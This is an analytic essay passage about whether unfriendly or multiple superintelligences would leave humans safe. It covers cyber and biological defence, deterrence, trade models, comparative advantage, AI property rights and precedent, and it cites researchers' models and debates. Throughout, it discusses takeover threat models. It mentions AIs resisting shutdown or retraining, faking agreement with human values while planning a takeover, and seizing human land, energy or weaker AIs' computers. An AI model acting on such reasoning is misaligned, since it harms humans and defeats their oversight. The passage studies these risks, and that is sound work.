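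Superintelligences might well reach the stage at which defenders win, but today's AIs have not. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which one AI system found 77 percent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. If both sides found that share in the 20-flaw example, the attacker would succeed 98 percent of the time. That figure assumes that each side finds flaws independently of the other. If both used the same AI, they would probably find mostly the same flaws, and a defender who looked first could fix them before anyone attacked.

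Bengio, Clare and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether AI helps attackers or defenders more in computer security, and that the answer depends partly on who gets access to the best models. They add that defenders in critical sectors find it hard to adopt AI tools because there are no standard ways to check their quality, whereas attackers can use whatever works. When they wrote in February, they knew of no real cyberattack that an AI had carried out from start to finish. The hack by OpenAI's agents, described earlier, came later in the year.

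Other researchers are also divided. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) predicts that AI will help attackers more than defenders, partly because it makes many small or unusual systems that human hackers ignored worth attacking. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) reports the security researcher Andrew Lohn's more mixed conclusion that AI will probably give defenders more products to protect, and more complex ones, but may also help them design products with fewer flaws.

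### Defending people against disease

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that people could also have good defences against an engineered virus, which even perfectly secure computers would not stop. He guesses that cleaner indoor air would reduce the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, that telling people as soon as they are infected would reduce it by a factor of 3, and that strengthening their immune systems would reduce it by a factor of 1.5. Someone with measles infects up to about 18 others in a population without immunity, so the combined factor of 18 would stop even measles from spreading. Sensors that read the genes of unfamiliar viruses could also raise the alarm before an infection that spread slowly and unnoticed had reached everyone.

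Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can by then install lamps, filters and sensors in buildings to protect people from engineered viruses. He calls this armouring the sheep instead of hunting the wolves. It would suit a friendly minority of superintelligences, because it protects people without giving their protector control over everyone else. But the defences have to be in place before the attack, and a hostile superintelligence could design its virus with them in mind. Even with the defences, a virus that would otherwise spread from each infected person to 40 others would still spread to more than two.

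Buterin's plan works only if the attacker doesn't control the authorities responsible for security in each place, can't hack all their defences at once, and can't persuade people that they don't need any. Kokotajlo accepts that a friendly rival could prepare in time for any particular attack, but he worries that a stronger AI would think of a different one or sabotage the preparations. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Yudkowsky doubts that people would build the defences in time. He asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots sometimes encourage. Another commenter argues that AIs would be designing the defences, and that if all the best AIs were allied against humans, they could make sure the crucial defences didn't work. That objection would largely fail if even one capable AI were friendly and people could tell which one it was.

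The present evidence is less encouraging for disease than for hacking. Bengio, Clare and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. They find little evidence on how well measures to protect society from AI would work. Buterin accepts that a war fought with AI-designed diseases would be extremely dangerous whatever anyone did. His argument about disease also doesn't cover mosquito-sized killer drones or "mirror life", which is artificial organisms built from mirror-image molecules. He thinks, though, that these would be less suited to a sudden, complete victory.

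### Deterring an attack

Defences that would save only some people could still make an attack less likely. Buterin argues that an AI which already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure might deter it. This deterrence works only if the attacker loses something by failing. If it kills half of humanity and the other superintelligences do nothing, it has little reason not to try again.

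*A Dark Forest of ASIs* (Continuations, 2025) compares a world of many artificial superintelligences (ASIs) to the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. An ASI that tried to dominate the others would risk destruction, so each might stay small and inconspicuous. An ASI that stayed small would also use fewer of the resources that humans need. The post acknowledges that the ASIs might instead unite against humanity.

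Mutual deterrence protects the superintelligences. A friendly AI would have to convince the others that it would fight a ruinous war over an attack on humans to extend that protection to them. In 1961, Charles de Gaulle asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would really be ready to trade New York for Paris. The friendly AI would face a harder version of the question, because a war could no longer save humans once they were dead. It could try to commit itself in advance to retaliating, but it would still have to know whom to punish. If there were ten other superintelligences, it might not be able to tell which one had released a virus.

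The friendly AI would also find it hard to avoid notice. Protecting eight billion people would take sensors, factories and weapons all over the world, and an attacker could tell from these which superintelligence it needed to disable first.

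## Whether unfriendly superintelligences would gain from trading with humans

Even if AI training goes so badly that no superintelligence is friendly, some might spare humans because they want what humans produce. A king who cares nothing for his subjects still has a reason not to starve the ones who grow his food. But this would protect humans only if they could offer something the AIs couldn't get more easily by force or by making it themselves.

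### Fleeing to a rival

The economist Henry Thompson models this kind of protection in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*. Suppose several equally strong superintelligences each control a territory. One of them wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which the humans in its territory produce. No human government can punish it, so it can take as much zinc as it likes. But the humans can move some of their production to a rival's territory, where the first AI can't take it.

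In each period, the AI can take everything or only part. It could also pay for the zinc, but taking part of it is always better for the AI. If it takes everything, the humans leave for good. Let *S* be what the AI gets in the period when it takes everything, *R* what it gets in each later period, and *T* what it gets in each period if it always takes only part. The AI values one unit received a period from now at *δ* units today, where *δ* is the discount factor, between 0 and 1.

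Taking part forever is worth *T* + *δT* + *δ*²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − *δ*). Taking everything is worth *S* + *δR*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* shows that moderation is at least as good when *T* ≥ (1 − *δ*)*S* + *δR*, or

*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *R*).

Suppose an AI gets 10 once and 2 per period afterwards if it takes everything, or 6 every period if it takes moderately. Moderation is worth at least as much as taking everything if the AI's discount factor is at least (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or 0.5, where both policies are worth 12. At 0.9, moderation is worth 60 and taking everything 28. At 0.3, moderation is worth 8.6 and taking everything 10.9, so the AI takes everything.

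Thompson expects superintelligences to be patient because they can make backups of themselves and have no natural lifespan. But a long-lived AI may still want resources early to invest them. If its own industry doubles every month, zinc that arrives a month late is worth half as much, so the monthly discount factor is 1/2, which is exactly the threshold. If the humans deliver once a year, the discount factor from one delivery to the next is 1/4,096. The AI might also lose the territory, and a 40 percent chance of losing it in each period would keep the discount factor at or below 0.6, however patient the AI was.

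The threat to leave also depends on the rival taking less. Thompson suggests that a rival might take less because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. A rival that wants the newcomers to stay also has a selfish reason to take less. A single friendly superintelligence with room for refugees would make the threat much stronger, even if the others always outvoted it.

Competition for people has sometimes restrained human rulers. After the Black Death killed at least a third of England's population, the Statute of Labourers of 1351 capped wages and restricted workers' movement. Landlords short of workers kept outbidding one another anyway, and wages rose. But rulers can also stop people from leaving. After about 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, its government built the Berlin Wall. A superintelligence could probably guard a border better than East Germany did.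 If superintelligences can reach agreements as easily as Dai expects, they could agree to return one another's refugees.

### When humans can't leave

If humans have nowhere else to go, one superintelligence effectively owns everything they will ever produce. Thompson argues that it would tax them instead of plundering them, because people who lose everything have less reason and less equipment to produce more. The condition is the same as before, except that *R* is now what the AI can take from impoverished humans.

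Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. Humans can respond by producing just enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. If the AI wants more and is patient enough, it will pay them in advance to produce more. This argument holds only if the AI can't force humans to work. Thompson accepts that a superintelligence might enslave humans, and argues that a patient owner would give its slaves healthcare and education if that raised their output.

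None of this ensures that humans stay at or above the baseline. If humans produce 10 each period and the AIs take 6, humans keep 4. If the AIs' technology has made humans ten times as productive, that is four times what they used to produce, far above the baseline. If their productivity hasn't changed, they have lost 60 percent of their income.

### Letting AIs own property and make contracts

Trade may be better for humans than taxation, but it requires each side to trust the other not to attack. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) argues that current law makes such trust harder. An AI is its company's property, so the company may shut it down or retrain it if their goals differ. This gives the AI a reason to resist and both sides a reason to strike first.

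In the model, each side gets 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked than if both did. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after one side won.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them. An AI could, for example, design a vaccine in return for computing time. A court can enforce a deal of that size, and both sides know they can make another afterwards. If each trade is worth 3 to each side and a successful attack is worth 5,000, then 1,667 trades are worth more than the attack.

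They call these numbers schematic and leave out discounting, which they say would generally just mean that more trades were needed. But with enough discounting, no number of trades would be enough. If *δ* is the discount factor from one trade to the next, an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth 3/(1 − *δ*), which reaches 5,000 only if *δ* is at least 0.9994. This is easier to meet when trades are more frequent. With one trade a day, it means a discount factor of about 0.8 per year, which a patient AI could easily meet. An AI whose industry doubled every month could not, unless the gains from trade also grew very quickly.

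The trading must also have no foreseeable end. If both sides knew which trade would be the last, each would do better to attack than to make that trade. Knowing that, each would want to attack one trade earlier, and so on back to the start. Salib agrees, in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, that both sides must believe profitable trade could continue indefinitely. An AI that was improving quickly might be able to predict roughly when it would stop needing humans.

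Salib and Goldstein support their argument with evidence that trade reduces violence between people. For example, Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have traded for centuries have less conflict between them today. This is good evidence that trade can keep the peace between groups that distrust each other, but the Hindus and Muslims had roughly equal abilities, and neither group could replace the other with machines.

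Salib and Goldstein make an exception for AIs that could reliably overpower humanity. Such an AI "may simply not need anything from humans", and giving it rights would make no difference. They think an AI could become far more capable than humans before reaching that point. It would have no reason for peace only if it gained little from human work and could win at almost no loss to itself, before humans could destroy the things it wanted. In a multipolar world, though, the superintelligences already hold power, and human courts could hardly force one to honour a contract. The superintelligences would have to enforce such contracts themselves, under whatever law they kept among themselves.

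### How much humans would have to add

Salib and Goldstein compare peace with war. Mohseni asks instead whether a peaceful deal would leave humans at the baseline, which is a harder condition to meet.

In Mohseni's model, an AI can give humans a share *x* of all resources in return for their help. Its output is then 1 − *x*, in proportion to the resources it keeps. Without human help, it keeps everything but is only a fraction *θ* as productive, so its output is *θ*. An AI that doesn't care about humans will therefore make a deal only if 1 − *x* is greater than *θ*, so the humans' share must be less than 1 − *θ*, the fraction of its productivity that the AI would lose without their help.

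Before advanced AI, humans had all the resources. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for humans, they need only a tenth of them to be as well off as before. Trade can therefore keep humans at that baseline only if the AI can produce less than 90 percent as much without them as with them. If it can produce 85 percent as much alone, humans add the other 15 percent, and giving them any share between 10 and 15 percent leaves both sides better off. If it can produce 95 percent as much alone, it will give humans at most 5 percent, half of what they need.

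Greater productivity keeps trade working for longer. If AI made resources a hundred times as productive in human hands, trade could work until the AI produced 99 percent as much without humans as with them. But once humans add nothing, no increase in productivity is enough, because the AI loses something with every unit it leaves them.

This condition doesn't depend on the AI's overall capability. If an AI becomes a thousand times as productive both with humans and without them, the share it is willing to pay stays the same. Mohseni assumes that more capable AIs will also need humans less, and names AI that can do all human work and robots that can run the whole supply chain for computing as two developments that would reduce this need. If new kinds of human work keep appearing, AIs may continue to need humans.

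Humans may also fall below the baseline even when they add a lot. A superintelligence that bargains well enough will give them only what it takes to keep them working or what they would have without a deal, whichever is more. If humans add 50 percent but will keep working for 3 percent, and would have even less without a deal, they could end up with little more than 3 percent. Mohseni calculated the outcome for 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A deal that kept humans at the baseline was possible in 62 percent of them, but bargaining produced such a deal in only 37 percent. These figures depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not estimates of probability.

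Competition between superintelligences helps with the bargaining problem. If several of them want to work with humans, they can bid against each other until humans receive everything they add. However many compete, none will offer more than that, because the winner would be worse off than if it had lost. When humans add 15 percent, competition could raise their share from 3 percent to 15 percent, which is above the 10 percent they need, but when they add only 5 percent, no amount of competition would give them enough. If the superintelligences are copies of one model, they may not compete at all.

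Humans also compete with one another. If a superintelligence can buy the same work from several groups of people, each group has a reason to undercut the others until they all get only what they would have without a deal. People keep their leverage only if they control something nobody else can supply, or if the suppliers act together. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 percent of the population controls computing and its supply chain. With an AI that doesn't care about humans, this group stays above the baseline until the AI can produce 92 percent as much alone as with human help. The other 95 percent are below the baseline by the time it can produce half as much alone, though this is largely because Mohseni assumes they bargain from a weaker position. A farmer in a country without a superintelligence would almost certainly belong to the larger group.

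Humans could also get a larger share by threatening to do damage. Suppose they need 10 percent of the AI's potential output, add 5 percent, and could destroy another 6 percent if talks failed. The AI would be better off giving them the 10 percent than having no deal. But it would be better off still if they didn't exist, so it would have a reason to try to disarm them. The threat also weakens as the AI grows, unless humans can do more and more damage.

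### Comparative advantage

Some economists and other writers argue that humans will always have something to trade, even if AI is better at everything. They rely on the principle of comparative advantage, which Salib and Goldstein illustrate with a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of legal work to do it. An accountant who takes an hour and charges $300 is slower but still worth hiring.

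An AI could be in the lawyer's position. Suppose it wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and has a limited number of chips. It could use some of its computing time to control robots that maintain its servers, but it would then find fewer primes. It may do better to hire humans for the maintenance and give them something it can easily produce in return, such as a vaccine formula. Salib and Goldstein point out that the more valuable the AI's computing time becomes, the more it gains from hiring someone else to do routine work.

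Even if an AI gains from hiring humans, the wage may be too low to live on. Suppose an hour of computing time is worth $50 to the AI, and it needs 36 seconds of that time to control a robot for a job that takes a person an hour. Hiring the person saves the AI 50 cents of computing time, so it will pay at most 50 cents an hour. If a person needs $1 for each hour worked to buy food and shelter, the AI gains from hiring them only at wages they can't survive on. If computing time becomes ten times as valuable, the maximum wage rises to $5. But if the AI also becomes a hundred times as fast at the job, the maximum falls to 5 cents.

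When Filan raised this problem, Salib agreed that wages could fall almost to zero and that the trouble of dealing with humans could prevent some trades. A job on a superintelligence's servers might be so hard to explain to a person that the AI would rather do it itself. Similarly, ants might do useful work for people if anyone could tell them what to do.

Whether an AI would gain from trade also depends on which resource it is short of. An AI short of computer chips can conserve them by employing people, who don't need chips to live. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would want to take over the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They hope that a very powerful AI would build fusion reactors, leaving chips as the bottleneck. But if it can use energy and materials to build more chips, the chip shortage may not last either.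 According to Mohseni, the economics writer Noah Smith, who defends the argument from comparative advantage, makes an exception if energy can be turned into computing, because an AI could then gain by starving humans to make more AI.

The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960, as tractors and motor vehicles took over their work. A horse could pull a plough as well in 1960 as in 1920, and horses surely still had a comparative advantage in some jobs, those where machines outperformed them by the least. But this did not protect horses whose work was worth less than their feed. Around 1920, about a quarter of the country's cropland grew feed for horses and mules, and once a tractor could do the work, farmers earned more by growing food for people on that land.

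People have some advantages that horses lacked. They can learn new jobs, refuse to work and make agreements, and they will own nearly everything when superintelligences arrive. They could live for a long time by selling or renting out what they own, even if nobody wanted their labour. But this works only as long as the superintelligences pay for property they could take.

The principle of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain by trading instead of ignoring each other, but not that the stronger party gains more from trade than from seizing what the weaker one has. An AI that saves 50 cents an hour by employing someone might gain several dollars by using the land and energy that keep that person alive.

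### Which assumptions fit superintelligences

The three models have different results mainly because of their different assumptions about how useful humans are, what humans can refuse to do and what resources they use up.

| Model | Do humans produce something the AI wants? | Can they leave or refuse? | Do they use resources the AI wants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* | Yes, in all the main cases | They can leave in one case and produce less in the others | Not apart from what they produce |
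| Salib and Goldstein | Yes, unless the AI is too powerful to need them | They can refuse to trade, and can fight | It depends on what the AI is short of |
| Mohseni | Less and less as the AI becomes independent | Yes, but refusing may leave them below the baseline | Yes, always |

Thompson's assumptions are most plausible soon after superintelligences appear, when the AIs might still need people to run mines, power stations and chip factories. In a multipolar world, each AI would have rivals that needed the same people, so one that mistreated its workers could fall behind one that treated them well. But every AI would also have a strong reason to replace its workers with robots, because people could stop work or move to a rival. As the robots improved, Mohseni's assumptions would become more accurate.

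Thompson thinks a superintelligence that needed nothing from humans would have little reason to steal from them, though it might still harm them with pollution. He suggests humans could pay it to pollute less, but it is hard to see what they could pay with if they had nothing it wanted. A friendly superintelligence could pay on their behalf, at prices like those described earlier.

Humans would be fine if superintelligences could get everything they wanted without touching anything that belongs to humans. Mohseni agrees that humans would then be no worse off, even if the superintelligences neither needed them nor cared about them. But while superintelligences still depended on Earth, they could cause a famine without attacking anyone, by outbidding people for farmland and electricity.

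Trade with unfriendly superintelligences is therefore most likely to protect humans in the early years, and humans could use that time to secure more lasting protection. Salib suggests to Filan that people could grant AIs rights if the AIs accept rules that slow AI progress, which would also prolong the period in which humans are useful. An AI might accept to avoid conflict, but it would have much less reason to keep the agreement once robots could do everything it had been paying people to do.

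## Whether a law among superintelligences would cover human property

Humans who could no longer find work could still live on what they owned, as long as the superintelligences respected their property. The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that such respect matters more than whether AIs share our values. He compared a future of vastly more capable robots to a foreign country where you have to retire. You would want low prices there and a law that kept people from robbing you, but you wouldn't expect them to need your skills. If the robots used the same law among themselves as they used with humans, people could live comfortably on their "retirement income". His follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, adds that modest savings could support many descendants if property stayed secure.

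A law among superintelligences would cover human property if they wanted the law for their own sake and found it hard to leave humans out, even if none of them were friendly to humans.

Hanson said little about why they would find it hard, but *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a blog post about his idea, offers an explanation. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it likes. A law is in effect a promise by a large majority to side with the victim of any attack. Anyone who wants to break that promise and rob a weak minority has to recruit a majority in secret, and each recruit has a reason to report the plot, because the others might punish them for keeping quiet. If the plot succeeds, the remaining group is smaller and, having robbed one minority, can more easily rob another, so many of the robbers should expect to be among the next victims.

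This explanation doesn't rely on kindness, so it could apply to AIs. But it works better when there are more of them, because millions of AIs would find it hard to plot in secret, while a plot among eleven equally powerful AIs needs only six.

### Assadi's argument

*The case for AI property rights*, by Guive Assadi, gives a fuller version of the argument. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. Like Salib and Goldstein, Assadi proposes letting AIs earn wages and own property, but Assadi doesn't assume that AIs will want human labour. The argument has four steps.

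1. AIs that work, invest and trade with one another need a rule about who owns what.
2. The rule already in force, that owners keep what they have, is a focal point, meaning a solution that people choose because they expect everyone else to choose it.
3. If the AIs robbed one class of owners, each AI would fear that it was next, and all of them would invest less.
4. So the AIs would leave even useless owners alone.

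The economist Thomas Schelling's classic example of a focal point is two people who have to meet in New York and can't communicate. Many people choose Grand Central station at noon. The place needn't be better than any other, and once each person expects the other to go there, neither gains by going somewhere else.

Assadi's main example is Alaska, where property is worth about $1 trillion, not counting what the federal government owns. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi accepts that goodwill is part of the reason they don't, but thinks the main reason is that no American would feel that their property was safe afterwards.

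In an AXRP interview with Filan, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent when the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories after 1917. A civil war caused some of that collapse, as Assadi acknowledges in an essay. The Bolsheviks also threatened nearly every owner in the country, so we can learn little from their example about what happens when a government robs only one narrow class.

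Between 1536 and 1540, Henry VIII closed about 800 religious houses in England and took their land, much of which he later sold. This set a precedent, and in 1547 the government of his son, Edward VI, also took the chantries, endowments that paid priests to pray for the dead. But ordinary landowners' property stayed fairly safe, and those who had bought monastic land now had more to defend. When Mary I restored Catholicism in the 1550s, she had to let them keep it. A seizure may therefore make only owners who resemble the victims fear that they will be next.

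### Rules that could replace the present one

The argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to another rule. Assadi considers three alternatives.

Under one of them, a single dominant AI owns everything. If it could do all its own work, it wouldn't need anyone else to invest, so it would have no reason to respect property. This is most likely if AI improves very quickly once AIs do the research. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. If the number of chips is fixed and research speeds up in proportion to software efficiency, each doubling of cumulative research takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes half as long and progress explodes. If *r* is 0.5, each takes about 1.4 times as long and progress slows.

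Assadi thinks *r* has recently been about as likely to be above 1 as below it, but would be lower if AIs had to improve without new chips or outside data. Assadi puts the chance of a software explosion at 5 to 10 percent. Without one, Assadi expects AIs to overtake people in different skills at different times, and so to work alongside people for years and build up savings under human law. When Assadi last edited the essay, in January 2026, models that could solve olympiad mathematics problems still struggled to book a flight. AI agents have since become much better at such chores, so the period of working alongside people may be shorter than Assadi expected.

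Another possible rule gives property only to AIs with superhuman coordination. Owners need property rules because they can't fully trust one another. If superintelligences could act as one, by inspecting each other's minds or merging, they could drop the rules and divide everything among themselves. Assadi doubts that AIs would overcome the problems of secrecy and commitment so completely. He adds that weaker AIs couldn't check a jointly built enforcer for hidden flaws. As long as AIs must judge one another by past behaviour, robbing humans could damage an AI's reputation.

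Even if AIs couldn't coordinate perfectly, they might coordinate so much better than humans that they would have no use for human institutions. Assadi compares this with Amazon and a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man couldn't understand Amazon's legal structures or software, but Amazon doesn't take his ice cream. Filan suggests that AIs might make a leap in coordination as large as the one that separates people from animals. Assadi replies that some AIs would probably fail to make that leap too, and would want to keep the older rules. The Amazon comparison leaves out the government, which is stronger than Amazon, protects the ice cream seller and depends partly on the votes of people like him. Humans would have no such protector unless some of the superintelligences chose to protect them.

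The last rule Assadi considers protects only the property of AIs. It requires a shared belief that AIs would rob only humans, but not exceptional coordination. Assadi thinks this belief is most likely if a powerful, clearly separate society of AIs suddenly meets human society. If many kinds of AI develop gradually and join companies and alliances that also include people, a war of all AIs against all humans would divide those organisations. Assadi also points out that most natural divisions between groups never lead to war, and that few wars aim at extermination.

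Assadi estimates the risk of a disaster such as human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if AIs get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the risk that remains with property rights comes from the chance that one AI, or a closely coordinated group, quickly outgrows the rest of the world economy.

### Hens and mice

Yudkowsky and Soares think superintelligences would much prefer a rule that covered only AIs. They don't expect other AIs to distrust an AI for robbing humans, just as you wouldn't think a man was a thief if you saw him take eggs from a hen in his barn.

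Unlike hens, whose claim to their eggs nobody ever recognised, humans would start with legal titles that AIs had relied on when they bought land or lent money. If the AIs cancelled those titles, they would have to decide whether they still owned what they had bought from people. They could probably solve this by agreeing on a date and honouring every sale made before it.

A man who takes eggs from his neighbour's hen steals from the neighbour, even though the hen has no property rights. Similarly, a friendly superintelligence could hold human land in its own name, so that anyone who took the land would be robbing an AI. Humans might then be safe even under a law that protected only AIs' property, provided the other superintelligences respected its claim. But humans would depend entirely on their protector, because they would have no claim of their own if it changed its mind.

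In Yudkowsky and Soares's other example, a city's laws give most of the property to mice, and the human residents have to obey whatever the mice choose by running across a board. Laws that give most of the wealth to those least able to defend it are unstable, so Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would soon hold almost all the power, though they can't say exactly how or when.

The mice own most of their city, whereas Assadi expects AIs to end up owning most of the world because they will earn more than people and invest it. This matters because the AIs have less to gain from robbing humans if humans own less. Suppose humans own a fraction *h* of all wealth, and robbing them would reduce the value of everything by a fraction *c*, because owners would invest less and spend more on guarding what they have. As a share of the original total, the AIs own 1 − *h* before the robbery and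 1 − *c* after it, so as a group they gain only if *c* is less than *h*. If humans own 90 percent, the AIs double their wealth even if the robbery destroys 80 percent of all value. If humans own 1 percent, the AIs lose if the robbery destroys more than 1 percent.

On this reasoning, humans are in most danger while they still own nearly everything and the AIs are already strong enough to take it. Slow progress helps only if AIs become rich before they become that strong. Once humans own a much smaller share, robbing them brings in much less, but it may also do less damage to other owners' confidence that their property is safe, since they might hardly notice that such a small group had been robbed.

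Some people think existing institutions could protect humans during the dangerous period. *On Owning Galaxies*, a blog post, criticises the belief that today's AI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies. One commenter defends a version of that belief, arguing that the later economy could grow out of the present one and money could keep its value if AIs keep following their developers' written specifications, which would tell them not to break national law. Another commenter replies that new elites often overthrow old ones during technological change, as industrial capitalists replaced the landed aristocracy. The defence also depends on AIs still obeying people, so it doesn't apply to superintelligences that respect property only out of self-interest.

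### Whether "AIs only" is a clear line

AIs could deny humans property rights on the basis of biology, which would make nearly every case easy to classify. Strength would give them no obvious place to draw the line, because a small AI that sorts parcels may be closer in ability to a person than to the strongest superintelligence. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* considers a clean division like the biological one the main danger, because each AI would expect the others to join an attack on humans, and all of them could treat the robbery as a special case that threatened nobody else. The post therefore favours a wide range of robots and human-robot combinations, with the same laws for all.

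Most legal systems today distinguish subjects, such as humans, who have rights and duties, from objects, which don't. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) finds that AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter. Assadi warns that denying AIs rights would make "AIs against humans" a natural way to divide the world, and points to slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people. In 1804, for example, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French in Haiti. *Against Coercion* (2026) similarly argues that AIs without rights would have an incentive to fake agreement with human values while they planned a takeover.

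If AIs had rights, they would have more to lose, but humans would still be biologically different from them. If a company had both human and AI shareholders, the AIs could cancel the humans' shares without closing any factories. People who had uploaded their minds or merged with machines would be harder to classify, and AIs might prefer to spare everyone rather than argue over these cases. They could also protect the uploads and exclude everyone with a body.

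There is a little evidence about the laws AIs would write for themselves. Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, asked models from six families to draft constitutions for a community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, one model played six or seven characters who debated and voted on the clauses. The drafts commonly protected agents from arbitrary termination, guaranteed them a minimum amount of computing power and gave vulnerable agents special protection. They included provisions about humans only when the prompt raised the subject.

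The special protection for vulnerable agents fits Assadi's expectation that AIs would want a law that covers the weak. But the models didn't extend this protection to humans, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. Neither result is strong evidence, because the task was to write a constitution for AIs, and the models had no property of their own to protect.

### Whether weaker AIs would defend humans

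Assadi expects the weaker AIs to be humans' main allies. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, A, B and C, in order of increasing ability, and humans no longer do useful work. The A AIs are still useful, but better AIs will eventually replace them, leaving them, like the humans, with savings and no job. A rule that only workers may own property would therefore be bad for the A AIs, as it would for anyone who expects to stop working.

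An AI could avoid that future by upgrading itself. Assadi replies that people might be able to upgrade themselves too. Filan thinks upgrading AIs would be easier, because developers can design them for it, whereas human brains didn't evolve to be easy to modify.

The strongest AIs might never expect to become obsolete. On AXRP, Filan imagines that they do 60 percent of all work, weaker AIs do 40 percent and humans do none. Assadi suggests that if the strongest AIs robbed the humans, the weaker ones might stop working or demand higher pay. Filan points out that the strongest AIs could then seize the weaker AIs' computers and use them to run copies of themselves. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy those computers first, and that small, cheap AIs may always be better for simple jobs.

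A weaker AI would have to decide whether defending humans was worth the risk. Suppose it owns 100 units and would use up 5 by joining a strike. Its chance of later losing everything is 10 percent if the humans keep their property and 30 percent if they don't. A strike that was certain to protect the humans' property would then save the AI 20 units on average, four times what it would give up. But it would see no benefit in striking if it thought the strongest AIs would rob it whenever they could, whatever happened to humans. It might also leave the strike to others, since success would set a precedent that protected it whether or not it took part.

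The coalition model described earlier supports the second possibility. In that model, three AIs could remove the humans without risk to themselves, because the three were already stable among themselves. Precedent protects humans only if robbing them changes how the AIs expect one another to behave.

Filan argues that if people who expect superintelligence cared about setting a good precedent, they would treat animals well in the hope that AIs will treat humans well. He thinks people who work on AI risk are more likely than others to be vegetarian, but that most still aren't. Assadi answers that animals don't respect one another's lives either, and that AIs will know from the start that stronger AIs are coming. Filan's observation is still discouraging, because people who work on AI risk have thought about the danger more than almost anyone.

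Even if every AI has a reason not to take human property, one might still do it. Filan supposes that each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of starting, after which the others would have less reason to refrain. If the AIs act independently, the chance that at least one starts is about 5 percent with 11 AIs and about 63 percent with 200. Assadi accepts the worry but suggests that AIs might police one another to protect the whole system.

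### Ownership that buys very little

Property law could survive and still leave humans poor. Assadi's argument is mostly about total expropriation, and Assadi expects wars and revolutions to continue and some owners to lose property in them. But AIs could also take most of what humans have through taxes that apply to everyone equally. Suppose a family's farm earns $20,000 a year and an AI could earn $2 million from the same land. An annual tax of 2 percent of what the land could earn would be $40,000, twice what the family makes. An AI using the land would keep 98 percent of its earnings and have no reason to see the tax as theft. Among AIs, obsolete ones would be the most likely to object, since they would also have trouble paying it.

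The family could sell the farm, perhaps for a fortune. But if farmland were worth that much for other uses, food would become very expensive, and people without land would be worse off. Secure property rights help only people who own property, and the poorer half of humanity owns about 2 percent of the world's wealth. Most of these people live on wages, which no property law protects.

The modest savings Hanson describes might not be enough either, because they would support people only if they grew at least as fast as the price of what people need. If $1,000 doubled ten times, it would become about $1 million. But if the price of food also doubled ten times, the money would buy no more food than before, and if the price doubled twelve times, it would buy only a quarter as much.

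The AIs could also change the law. Hanson notes in his original post that immigrants to a democracy might vote to overturn the laws that protect the people already there, and AIs that could vote might do the same. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises the possibility that AIs could make laws that humans and weaker AIs can't follow in practice. Fines for breaking such laws could gradually transfer human property to the AIs without anyone abolishing human property rights.

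English landowners used new laws to take land from weaker people without making their own property less secure. Between 1604 and 1914, Parliament passed more than 5,200 enclosure Acts, which turned about a fifth of England's land into private holdings. Villagers had long grazed animals and gathered fuel on much of it by custom. Many received a small plot in exchange for those rights, and others received nothing. The landowners who gained had little reason to fear losing their own land, because landowners controlled Parliament.

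## Whether the strong have reason to treat the weak well

Villagers who lost their common land could say it was unfair, but they couldn't make Parliament care. Humans would be in a similar position among superintelligences that didn't need their work, fear them or feel anything for them. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the strong have any reason to treat the weak well in such cases.

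### The Melian dialogue

In 416 BC, Athens sent 38 ships and about 3,000 heavy infantry to Melos, a small island that had tried to stay neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta. The Melians could pay tribute and keep their land, or face a siege. In *The History of the Peloponnesian War*, Thucydides writes that the Athenian envoys refused to discuss whether this was just. They told the Melians that justice matters only when the two sides are equally strong, and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

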